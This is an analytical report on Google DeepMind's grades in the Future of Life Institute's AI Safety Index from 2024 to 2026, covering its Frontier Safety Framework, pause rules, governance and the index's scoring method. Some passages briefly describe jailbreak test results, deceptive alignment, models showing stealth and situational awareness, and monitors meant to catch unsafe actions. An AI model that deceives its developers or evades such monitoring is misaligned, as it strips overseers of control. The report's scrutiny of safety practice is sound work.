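# Google DeepMind's D+ in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2024

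## Why the panel marked Google DeepMind down

The AI Safety Index is a report card on AI companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the first edition on December 11, 2024. A panel of seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, graded Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Elon Musk's x.AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, came second to Anthropic with 1.55 points out of a possible 4.3, a D+.

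FLI gathered the evidence, mostly from public documents, and set it out for the panel on a grading sheet, along with a rough definition of each letter grade. The sheet covered 42 indicators, or items of evidence, in six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety Strategy, Governance & Accountability, and Transparency & Communication. The panelists graded each domain separately. FLI converted their letters into points, with 1.0 for a D and about a third of a point more for a D+, and a company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

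Google DeepMind's lowest grade, a D- for Safety Frameworks, is also the easiest to check because it rests on a single seven-page document. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, also known as the Seoul commitments, all six companies in the index promised to publish policies with thresholds for unacceptable risk, stronger safeguards for high-risk models and conditions for pausing. Only three had done so when the panel graded them, including Google DeepMind, whose *Frontier Safety Framework* came out the same month as the commitments. The argument for the panel's grade is that the framework explains what the company worries about and how often it plans to test, but not who decides what to do about a bad result or who outside the company would notice if nobody acted.

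### How the first framework works

For the framework, Google DeepMind's staff identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine-learning research and development. They then worked out the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm in those ways, and called each minimum a Critical Capability Level. Version 1.0 has seven of these levels, one for autonomy and two for each of the other areas. One of the cybersecurity levels is "Capable of enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks", such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. A model would reach the higher of the two machine-learning levels if it could automate all AI research and development at a fraction of the human labor cost.

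To catch a model before it gets that far, the company planned "early warning evaluations", tests with a pass mark below the threshold. It aimed to run them at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute combines model size, the amount of training data, computing power and algorithmic progress. By Google DeepMind's rough estimate, a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The pass mark should be low enough that a model trips the warning while it is still at least one full testing interval short of the threshold. A model that doesn't trip it in one round should then be unable to cross the threshold before the next. The plan is sensible in principle, but it requires the company to predict fairly well how abilities grow with compute.

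Once a model triggers the warning, the company writes a response plan based on the threshold, the test results and how it plans to deploy the model. Google DeepMind described five security levels for protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can strip out the safeguards. Level 0 is ordinary industry practice. Level 1 restricts access to the most valuable models, and level 2 stops most people outside the core research team from reaching the weights on their own. At level 3, developers can reach the weights only through hardened workstations with extra logging, and at level 4 the weights are generally out of reach of any human. But the company described these as measures that "may be applied", and it did not match thresholds to levels. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon might get level 1 or level 4. The first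 version of the framework deals with misuse, and Google DeepMind left to future versions both the matching and any protection against models that act against people of their own accord.

The conditional pause has a similar gap. If a model triggers the warning before the safeguards are ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". Its example of an additional protocol is a more precise early warning evaluation, so the company could respond to a warning by refining the test. This is defensible, since a more precise test might show that the model is further from the threshold than it seemed, and the same sentence sets the goal that no model should reach a critical level without appropriate security or be deployed at that level without appropriate safeguards. Still, the company alone judges whether the alternative is good enough,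 and it's hard to see what an outsider could call a breach. The panel thought that all three published frameworks were too vague about pauses. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), FLI's reviewers said in July 2026 that Google DeepMind and three rivals had weakened or dropped such commitments.

One more thing counted against the document in December 2024. Google DeepMind called it exploratory and aimed to have it in place by early 2025, so the panel was grading a policy that was not yet due to be in force. (The company has since replaced it several times, most recently in April 2026 according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version.)

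### What rival policies promised

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gave graders a side-by-side comparison of the three published frameworks. Two rows look worst for Google DeepMind. Under "Adherence", which covers internal measures to make sure the company follows its own policy, the entry is only "No relevant information". Under "Assurance", which covers outside checks, FLI could quote only intentions. The company was "exploring" when to alert relevant outside bodies, and would explore how to involve independent third parties.

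| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test again after | 6x effective compute, or 3 months of fine-tuning | More than 2x effective compute | 4x effective compute, or 6 months of fine-tuning and similar gains |
| Who decides | Not stated | Chief executive, advised by a Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board before deployment |
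| Internal enforcement | Not stated | A dedicated team, reports to the board, safety drills | The same officer, anonymous reports of breaches, drills |
| Outside checks | Under exploration | Independent audits of test results | Outside review of procedures about once a year |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, or "additional protocols" | No deployment above "medium" risk, no further development above "high" | Equivalent interim measures; failing those, withdraw the model or delete its weights |

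Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) goes furthest on enforcement. Its Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports of noncompliance and must promptly tell the board about any that pose material risk. Staff can report anonymously, and complaints about the officer go to the board. Anthropic also ruled out non-disparagement clauses that would stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. The yearly outside review covered whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was safe. (Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4.) OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results and the matching safeguards. It also labeled its policy a beta, and FLI told the graders it was unclear whether all of the policy was in operation.

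*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) supports a gentler reading. It was published by METR, a nonprofit that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and it describes the same three companies alike as expressing intentions to explore accountability mechanisms. That description summarizes a comparison from August 2024, two months before Anthropic's revision, so it doesn't undo the contrast with Anthropic. It is still a useful reminder about OpenAI, since FLI quoted the rivals' promises to arrange audits and reviews but no results from any.

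FLI's grading scale required external oversight for a C or higher. A C meant that a framework "will probably protect society from unacceptable levels of risk" and that an "external oversight mechanism encourages framework compliance". A D meant that the framework "might protect society from unacceptable levels of risk", or that the company was still writing it. Google DeepMind had no external oversight mechanism, so a grader who followed the wording could not give it a C.

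Google DeepMind probably got this D- more for a lack of detail than for the missing enforcement. Reviewers complained that outsiders could not tell from either its document or OpenAI's whether the framework would be effective. OpenAI promised both enforcement and audits but scored 0.90, also a D-, against Google DeepMind's 0.80. The gap should have been wider if missing enforcement had been the main reason.

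Google DeepMind's own safety researchers conceded part of this before the index came out. In August 2024 the company's AGI Safety & Alignment team, which works on existential risk from AI, posted a summary of its work, *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across most tasks.) The team agreed with critics that the framework "doesn't include commitments". Its reason was that the science was young and best practice would have to change. It wrote that what mattered in the end was whether the work got done, and that it had run dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 1.5 that it thought sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence.

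This answer is decent for Gemini 1.5 but weaker for a later model that tests badly just before launch, which seems to be the case the panel had in mind. Its reviewers repeatedly said that companies without independent oversight could not resist cutting corners for profit, and several said that without strong outside review, nobody could trust the risk levels reported under a framework.

### Staff posts in place of a strategy

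Google DeepMind got a D for Existential Safety Strategy. In this category, FLI looked for a published plan to keep increasingly advanced AI under human control, and it found no official one from any of the six companies. For Google DeepMind, it instead listed a series of posts by alignment staff from 2022, 2023 and 2024. The August 2024 summary was the latest and fullest of these.

The team described three "big bets" there. Amplified oversight tries to give human supervisors something close to a full understanding of why a system produced its output, even when the system is far more able than they are. Frontier safety is the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to read a model's internal workings. The team then wrote that these bets "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk", and gave an example. Suppose amplified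 oversight worked perfectly in training. A system could still behave badly in situations unlike the ones it trained on, so the company would also need other defenses, such as monitoring. The team was revising its whole approach for this reason. (Its 2025 paper on the subject "remains the best place to read our overarching vision", according to Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*.)

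Company staff rarely publish a sentence like that, which critics can use against their employer, and FLI put it on the grading sheet. The panel's more basic objection was that a team's blog posts could not count as a meaningful picture of the whole organization's strategy, plans or principles. FLI did not print the reasoning behind this, but it is easy to infer. A member of the team put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on where one draws the boundaries. Such a team can describe its research, but it can't promise that Google will delay a product if the research goes badly. The team didn't claim otherwise in the summary, which it wrote as a recap for fellow researchers.

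The panel could compare it with Anthropic's equivalent, an essay called "Core Views on AI Safety" that set out what the company would do if making AI safe turned out to be easy, hard or impossible. If it proved impossible, Anthropic said it would push to halt AI progress. The reviewers thought even this approach unlikely to prevent the major risks of superintelligent AI, and gave it a D+.

The panel gave Google DeepMind credit for its research, naming it as one of only three companies seriously researching how humans can remain in control. It called the company's updates useful, if immature and inadequate to ensure safety. "Immature" fairly describes some of the results in the *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind* summary. One line of work has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend. In the team's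 experiments, judges who heard a debate did much worse than judges with access to all the information, although theory suggested that they should do about as well. Where both sides had the same information, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. More positively, the company had released Gemma Scope, a free set of tools for looking inside two of its smaller models, and had helped pay for an industry fund for outside safety research.

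FLI's scale assigned an F to a company with "no strategy given". The panel refused to treat the posts as company strategy, so a D was arguably generous. It put Google DeepMind slightly ahead of OpenAI, even though OpenAI had a company-level document, which the reviewers regarded as principles rather than a plan.

### Governance under Alphabet

The reviewers gave Google DeepMind a D+ for Governance & Accountability, mainly because of its ownership. The company belongs to Google, whose parent is Alphabet, and the panel thought this profit-driven structure limited its freedom to put safety first. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held 51.3% of the shareholder vote, that Google DeepMind's relationship with Google's leadership was not transparent, and that the company had tried and failed to win more independence in 2021. At least on paper,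 nobody at Google DeepMind had a power comparable to that of Anthropic's trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a growing share of its board.

Google DeepMind had two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council is a rotating group of the company's leaders who make recommendations about developing and releasing models. The AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems. The company's current account of them, *Responsibility & Safety*, names its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and a vice president, Helen King, as co-chairs of the first council, and describes that council's role as evaluating projects against Google's AI principles and advising the teams behind them. So insiders run both councils, and the company does not mention a power to block a release. The councils may well have a lot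 of influence in practice, but the graders had no way of telling.

FLI found no public information on whistleblowing at Google DeepMind. That isn't evidence of bad treatment, and disclosure sometimes made a company look worse. OpenAI's entry in the same row was long mainly because reporters had exposed its severe exit agreements. But two people from Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for the right to warn about AI risks without retaliation, so the issue mattered to at least some of the staff.

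The military entry is the most awkward for the company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders secured a term in the agreement barring military or surveillance use of its technology. In 2018, DeepMind signed a pledge that machines should never decide to take a human life. Google nevertheless sells AI services to militaries. In May 2024, 200 Google DeepMind workers signed a letter calling for an end to those contracts, which they said broke Google's own AI rules, and TIME reported that the leadership had not responded. If Google could sell to militaries despite a term in the purchase agreement, a grader might reasonably wonder how well a voluntary safety framework would hold. The panel may not have reasoned this way, since its published summary mentions only Alphabet's structure and, in the company's favor, its mission statement and its commitment to safety frameworks.

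### Lobbying

In Transparency & Communication, where Google DeepMind got a D, the reviewers criticized lobbying most sharply. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had all worked against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and against parts of the EU AI Act. The evidence on the California bill is solid, because FLI linked to a letter of opposition addressed to a state senator. The evidence on the EU AI Act is vaguer, because FLI wrote that Google DeepMind had lobbied European institutions "to evade regulations" without saying which provisions it meant. For OpenAI, it specified that the dispute was over whether ChatGPT should count as high-risk. By contrast, Elon Musk of x.AI publicly supported SB 1047, and Anthropic first lobbied to weaken it, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

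The panel gave Google DeepMind credit because its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had signed a public statement on extreme AI risk together with Legg and Ibrahim, but FLI noted that Google's own leadership had not explicitly acknowledged such risks. Google's Gemini 1 Ultra met 47 of the 100 yes-or-no items on Stanford's transparency index, compared with 49 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 51 for Anthropic's Claude 3 and 60 for Meta's Llama 2.

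### What the panel praised

Google DeepMind did much better where graders could look at tests and products instead of promises. It tied with OpenAI at C for Risk Assessment, and the reviewers commended both companies and Anthropic for more rigorous dangerous-capability tests than the rest. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only flagship model with a plain "yes" for testing on all five kinds of danger FLI listed: cyberattacks, biological risks, autonomy, scheming and manipulation. The company had also run four persuasion experiments with 100 participants each, given paid outside testers several weeks of access with the option to turn off safety filters, and hired professional forecasters to predict when dangerous capabilities would arrive.

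The grade was a C, which FLI defined as serious effort "with notable limitations", and the sheet contains several. There was no uplift study, a trial of whether people with access to the model get further with a dangerous task than people without it. FLI could not tell whether the company had tested a version of Gemini without its harmlessness training, which matters because such training can hide what a model is able to do. The panel welcomed the company's bug bounty for model vulnerabilities, but the bounty did not cover jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

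Google DeepMind received its best grade, a C+, in Current Harms. The panel called SynthID, the company's watermarking system, a leading practice. It marks text, images and video from Google's AI tools with changes that people can't perceive. OpenAI instead relied on labels in an image's metadata, which FLI described as trivial to remove. But reviewers objected that Google uses people's conversations with its models to improve the service.

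Gemini 1.5 Pro also had the best results on both jailbreak tests in the index. On the leaderboard of Scale, an AI data company, it had 8 violations, against 10 for Meta's Llama 3.1, 16 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 67 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In an arena run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 41 of 3,051 attempts against Gemini (1.3%), compared with 43 of 2,780 against Claude (1.5%) and 4.1% of attempts against GPT-4o. Gemini's lead over Claude in the arena is too small to mean much. Its lead over GPT-4o is large on both tests, although FLI treated o1-preview as OpenAI's flagship elsewhere on the sheet. Despite these results, the panel counted every flagship model, including Gemini, as vulnerable to jailbreaks.

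## How Google DeepMind answered and what it has changed

Before the panel graded the companies, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent each one a survey of 85 questions, on subjects from cybersecurity to existential safety. The survey gave each company a chance to fill gaps in the public record, and FLI passed the replies to the graders. Google DeepMind sent an email of links instead of filling in the survey, and FLI printed the email at the back of the index.

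### The email of links

The company sorted its links by the survey's categories and hoped they would "help on many of the questions". For cybersecurity, governance, transparency and risk assessment, it linked to the same description of its policies as of October 2023, prepared for that year's AI Safety Summit. This was the only document it offered for transparency. For other categories, it added the Frontier Safety Framework, papers on testing Gemini for dangerous capabilities, and its review of the biosecurity risks of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. It also linked to its work on watermarking and child safety. It listed nine articles, podcasts and talks for the views of Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg on AI safety.

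Much of this is real evidence, and the panel praised some of the same work. But all of it was already public, and the survey asked for more than public information. It asked, for example, whether staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators or an independent organization, and how high a probability of global catastrophe the company would accept without pausing development. Google DeepMind addressed neither question in its email.

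Anthropic and Meta also sent links, and OpenAI declined to share anything. Only x.AI and Zhipu AI filled in the form, but doing so doesn't prove much about safety. On the form, x.AI answered "Not E's style" when asked whether it had an internal body to review the release of highly capable models.

### Work that outsiders can't see

Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME's request for comment when the index came out. In July 2025, FLI published a second edition on the same day that SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published its own ratings. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told The Guardian (*AI firms 'unprepared' for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns*, 2025) that the reports did not take into account "all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts" and that the company's approach "extends well beyond what's captured". In a longer version of the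 statement, given to TIME, the spokesperson said the reports had also left out some industry benchmarks. After the December 2025 edition, a Google spokesperson pointed to the Frontier Safety Framework, according to The Independent.

The July statement did not name the missing work, but the argument behind it is serious. Much of an AI company's safety work happens out of public view. For example, security staff may stop an intrusion, or testers may find that a model gives real help with a pathogen and delay its launch by a month. Publishing the details could help an attacker. A panel that grades documents will therefore tend to underrate companies that do more safety work than they write about. The index's design partly supports this argument, because FLI asked about cybersecurity in its survey but did not make it one of the 42 indicators. Google probably has more experience defending computer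 systems than any of the other five companies' owners, and little of that experience could show up in the grade.

Outsiders can't give credit for work they have no way to check. Tegan Maharaj, one of the graders, told TIME in December 2024 that good intentions can easily mislead a company that answers to nobody. The survey also invited the company to disclose things that were not yet public. It was poorly suited to real secrets, since FLI published the answers, but a whistleblowing policy isn't one. A company can let an independent auditor inspect work that has to stay confidential and publish only the verdict. The panel was asking for this sort of check, so the company's argument supports audits more than it supports a higher grade without them.

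Hidden work also can't explain all of the low marks. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% in July 2025, against 35% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI. Its founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google DeepMind did some good safety research but scored comparatively low because its policies contained few solid commitments. Companies make such commitments in public, so any others would have been visible.

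### Three revisions of the framework

The panel gave its lowest grade to the Frontier Safety Framework, which is also what Google DeepMind has changed the most on paper. It published version 2.0 in February 2025, version 3.0 in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that version 3.1 was still the newest in late September.

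According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the company extended the framework beyond misuse in version 2.0 to include deceptive alignment. This is the danger that a model appears to cooperate while pursuing its own aims. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) defined its thresholds more precisely and described how it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

Version 3.1 has five Critical Capability Levels. Three cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other two concern AI research. One is for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other is for a model that could fully automate any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. Below these, the company added two "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm. One is for models that show stealth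 and awareness of their own situation.

Some of the new detail directly addresses the panel's concerns. Google DeepMind now recommends a security level for each critical threshold, which it did not do in the first version. For the three misuse thresholds, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which Rijo notes the company links to protection against insiders and non-state attackers. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

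Enforcement and external assurance have changed much less. Google DeepMind now commits to involving outside parties "where required or appropriate", so the company decides when to involve them unless the law requires it. Version 3.1 has a new section on internal governance, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the graders agreed. They asked for an executive risk officer and an independent audit, and wrote that it was still unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

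### The pause commitment

On pausing, the panel thinks the company has gone backward. The first version offered a pause as one of two options if safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.1 contains rules for when a model may go ahead. For a model that has reached a misuse threshold, the company must judge that its safeguards bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, but only before an external release. Internal use and further development require adequate security for the model's weights and nothing else. (The rules for the AI research thresholds are a little stricter, since they also cover high-risk internal use.)

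Google DeepMind now also considers what its rivals do. When it judges whether a release is acceptable, it may take into account that similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. It may also accept security below the recommended level if its security still matches or exceeds what other companies give similar models. The company reasons that some protections greatly benefit society only if the whole industry adopts them.

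This reasoning is sound for a single release. If anyone can already download an unguarded model that helps with cyberattacks, withholding another one achieves little. The reasoning is worse as a rule for a whole industry, because each company can point to its least careful rival. The company that wants to release the model also makes the comparison here.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported in July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing conditions about competitors. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". FLI told Google DeepMind in particular to reverse its "backsliding". Hassabis had by then said he would support a pause in frontier development, but FLI noted that every such call from a company leader depended on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time.

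The company can still hold a model back without a firm promise to do so. In September 2026, Google said it would for now give only a limited group access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is decent evidence that safety concerns can affect a launch, but weaker evidence of what the company would do if a rival had already released a similar model.

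### A strategy paper

In 2024 the panel refused to treat blog posts by alignment staff as the company's strategy for existential safety. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, and presented it on its website. The paper sorts the dangers into misuse, misalignment (a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend), mistakes, and structural risks that arise from many actors at once. It is 108 pages long, according to Mezha's *Google DeepMind detailed all the ways AGI could destroy the world*.

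One proposed defense is a monitor that watches an AI system's actions. In its account of the paper, Google DeepMind (2025) stressed that the monitor has to detect when it can't determine whether an action is safe, and then reject the action or flag it for further review. The company also described a training method called MONA, which rewards a system for short-term results so that any long-term planning stays understandable to people.

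The paper is a much better answer to the panel than a set of staff posts, but the grade has stayed at D. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, the Future of Life Institute found that no company had shown a credible plan for preventing loss of control, and it noted the lack of quantitative safety plans in particular. In July 2026 the panel counted Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments among the industry's constructive attempts but judged those attempts "entirely inadequate".

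The graders' reason was that "detection is not prevention", a criticism of both interpretability and reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Helen King of Google DeepMind had been more hopeful about reading models' reasoning. She told Semafor in February 2025 that reasoning models might give more insight into how they work, like a pupil who has to explain an answer in an exam. The criticism seems a bit harsh when a monitor can block an action, though the monitor must detect the danger first.

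### Whistleblowing, the survey and Alphabet

Google DeepMind has fixed two simpler problems. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that OpenAI was still the only company with a published whistleblowing policy. Fortune (2025) reported that by December, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, was citing Google's openness about its policy as an example of progress. By then Google DeepMind had also begun to answer the survey, as had every other American company in the index except Meta, which did so by July 2026.

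The formal grounds for the panel's worry about Alphabet's control seem unchanged, but later events have given new reasons for it. In August 2026 Google announced that it was moving a 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, the part of Google that deals with governments and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported fears that the team would lose independence and access. FLI also listed Google DeepMind among the companies that had once banned military uses of their AI but had reversed that policy by 2026, and it again asked the company to align its lobbying with its stated commitments.

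### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

British lawmakers made the sharpest public complaint about the company's transparency since the first index. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini explained the delay by calling the release "experimental", although the company had already offered the model to all its free users.

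According to TIME, 22 days after the release Google published an eight-page model card with only a brief section on safety. On April 28 it added a 17-page document, in which it concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous advances in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

In August, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter, released by the campaign group PauseAI UK, that accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timeline and name its outside testers, according to Fortune (2025). A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping its public promises, including those from Seoul. The spokesperson said the UK government's AI Security Institute had checked the model, and named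 three other outside testers. But Google had given the institute access only after the release.

The lawmakers were asking for a timeline that the Seoul commitments apparently lacked, so the company may have kept its promise as written. The episode also bears on the company's argument about unseen work, because it says it had tested the model before release. If so, anyone who inferred from the missing report that it had run no tests was wrong. But for about a month the public had only the company's word for this.

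### Later grades

Google DeepMind's overall grade rose to a C- (1.76) in July 2025 and a C in December 2025, and has stayed there. The December 2025 grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's online scorecard, and the July 2026 grades come from its latest report.

| | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D+ (1.55) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Risk Assessment | C | C+ | C+ |
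| Current Harms | C+ | C | C |
| Safety Frameworks | D- | C+ | C |
| Existential Safety | D | D | D |
| Governance & Accountability | D+ | C- | C- |
| Transparency & Communication (later Information Sharing) | D | C | B- |

The largest gains are in frameworks and transparency, which fits the changes the company made. But the rise isn't a clean measure of improvement. FLI cut the number of indicators from 42 to 35 by December 2025, then raised it to 37 in July 2026. The number of companies graded grew from six to nine, and only four of the seven graders in July 2026 had been on the first panel. The July 2025 edition included SaferAI's grades for safety frameworks, according to FLI's announcement. Answering the survey is itself one of the ten indicators under Information Sharing.

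The last two editions are the best to compare because FLI kept all 35 indicators and added only two, both under Current Harms. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 between them, too little to mean much. The score rose only before then, while FLI was changing the index most.

Google DeepMind's score rose by 0.46 points from December 2024 to July 2026, but the company slipped from second place to third. Most of its main American competitors gained more, with OpenAI up 0.96 points, Meta 0.67 and Anthropic 0.53, while x.AI's score fell. Some of the shared rise could come from the new indicators and graders, and some from companies learning what FLI looks for.

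## Whether the method supports the grade

Google DeepMind's score of 1.55 was 0.15 short of a C-. It would have reached that grade if every grader had graded the company one step higher in three of the six domains, for example by giving a D+ instead of a D. Because the gap is small, it matters how FLI collected and combined the grades.

Few named critics challenged the December 2024 edition. TIME's story on the launch quoted three panelists and nobody who disagreed with them, and Google DeepMind objected publicly only after the second edition. Most of the objections worth testing come from checking FLI's report for internal consistency, which is fairly easy because FLI published the evidence, the instructions to graders and the survey.

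### The survey penalty

The Future of Life Institute lowered the Transparency & Communication grade of companies that did not take part in its survey, but it was inconsistent about the size of the penalty. In the report's main text, it described the penalty as "one grade step", which would normally mean about a third of a point, the distance from a D to a D+. On the grading sheet, it told the panel it would deduct "one grade point", which is a whole letter. The institute later corrected other errors in the report but left "one grade step" in the text.

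FLI also didn't make clear whether a company that sent only links was penalized. The penalty was for companies that "chose not to engage with the survey", according to the main text, or that "refused to send back our survey", according to the grading sheet. Google DeepMind replied, but not on the form, and FLI's entry for it reads "Not engaged with targeted questions". So FLI probably penalized it, along with Anthropic and Meta.

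Google DeepMind's overall grade could depend on the size of the penalty. If the company lost a full point, removing the penalty would raise its transparency score from 1.13 to 2.13 and its overall score to 1.72, a C-. If it lost a third of a point, its overall score would rise only to 1.61, still a D+.

FLI's wording elsewhere gives conflicting evidence about whether a grade step equals a full point. FLI considered a bonus for smaller companies, which it called "1/3 extra point" in the text and "⅓ grade step" on the grading sheet. That would make the two equal. But FLI also wrote that leaving out the bonus did not change the ranking, and a third of a point would have lifted Zhipu AI from 1.11 to 1.44, past OpenAI's 1.32. That statement holds only if a step is smaller than a point.

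The grading scale is a slightly better clue to the size of the penalty. FLI defined a C in this domain as typically opposing safety regulation, with moderate transparency and some acknowledgment of catastrophic risks, which describes Google DeepMind well. A D meant that the company did not acknowledge such risks, but Google DeepMind's leaders had acknowledged them. A score of 2.13 before the penalty would therefore make more sense than 1.46. This makes a full-point penalty seem somewhat more likely, though graders did not always follow the scales closely.

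FLI defends the penalty as a way to encourage companies to take part and to recognize the value of openness. Google DeepMind filled in a later survey, so the incentive may have worked. But the penalty is based on openness toward FLI rather than toward the public. Google DeepMind had published a paper with 29 pages of dangerous-capability tests on its first Gemini models, plus a 44-page appendix. It had also published more tests in its report on Gemini 1.5. FLI found no published safety evaluations for x.AI's Grok 2, yet x.AI, which answered the survey, scored 2.23 for transparency, a C.

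Musk's support for SB 1047 and his long record of warnings about AI surely helped x.AI. Still, a full-point penalty would account for 1.00 of the 1.10-point gap between the two companies. On the form, x.AI disclosed that it had no cybersecurity experts working on frontier AI and no safety team yet. It's good that the company was candid, but the public can learn more about whether a model is dangerous from published test results.

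### Rounding and weights

FLI rounded scores down to a letter grade, so a company needed 1.70 for a C-. Rounding to the closest grade would give Google DeepMind a C- and raise Meta from an F to a D-. Either rule is defensible, and there is no sign that FLI chose one to hurt Google DeepMind. The company's C- for a score of 1.76 in the index's second edition is consistent with the same cutoff.

Equal weights for the six domains are harder to justify. FLI supplied ten indicators for Governance & Accountability but only four for Existential Safety Strategy, and each domain counted for a sixth of the total. Graders could also weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. The published scores can be combined in other ways:

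| Rule | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.55 (D+) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Closest letter instead of rounding down | 1.55 (C-) | 1.32 (D+) |
| A third of a point restored in Transparency & Communication | 1.61 (D+) | 1.38 (D+) |
| A full point restored in Transparency & Communication | 1.72 (C-) | 1.49 (D+) |
| Domains weighted by number of indicators | 1.63 (D+) | 1.37 (D+) |
| Without Safety Frameworks | 1.70 (C-) | 1.40 (D+) |
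| Without Transparency & Communication | 1.64 (D+) | 1.41 (D+) |
| Without Current Harms | 1.36 (D+) | 1.25 (D) |
| Only Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety Strategy | 1.33 (D+) | 1.31 (D+) |
| Lowest domain only | 0.80 (D-) | 0.88 (D-) |

Under every average here, Google DeepMind gets a D+ or a C-. If Safety Frameworks is dropped, its score clears the cutoff for a C- by only two thousandths of a point, and there's little reason to drop that domain from an index about safety. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk would instead keep only the three domains closest to it, which lowers the score to 1.33.

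One could also object to averaging because it lets a good watermark make up for the lack of a plan to control a dangerous model. If companies were graded by their weakest domain instead, Google DeepMind would get a D-. That rule seems too harsh for an index that covers both carbon offsets and biological weapons, but it shows that not every choice of method lowered the company's grade.

### The lead over OpenAI

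Google DeepMind's second place is less well supported than its grade. Its six domain scores add up to 1.39 points more than OpenAI's, and 0.82 of those points come from Current Harms. On the three domains closest to catastrophic risk, the gap is only 0.02, which is too small to be meaningful.

Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI in Current Harms depends partly on which OpenAI model FLI used. For three of the four safety benchmarks in this domain, FLI used GPT-4o instead of OpenAI's flagship, o1-preview. On one of the three, AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, Gemini scored 0.822 and GPT-4o 0.630. The fourth, TrustLLM, included o1-preview, and Gemini led by only 0.741 to 0.722. The benchmarks measure different things, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that o1-preview would have done better on the others. But OpenAI's D+ in this domain may reflect GPT-4o's performance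 more than o1-preview's.

### An absolute scale

FLI told graders to use an absolute scale instead of ranking the companies against each other. For an A in Existential Safety Strategy, a company needed "strong quantitative guarantees" against catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI. Nobody can currently offer such guarantees, and Stuart Russell, one of the graders, told TIME that they do not seem possible with the current approach of training huge black boxes on vast amounts of data.

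An absolute standard is right if the question is whether the public is safe. On a curve, the best company in a reckless industry would get an A. If FLI had scaled the scores so that Anthropic's 2.13 became an A, Google DeepMind would have received a B- for the same practices. Readers would probably have concluded that the company had its risks mostly under control, which the panel did not believe.

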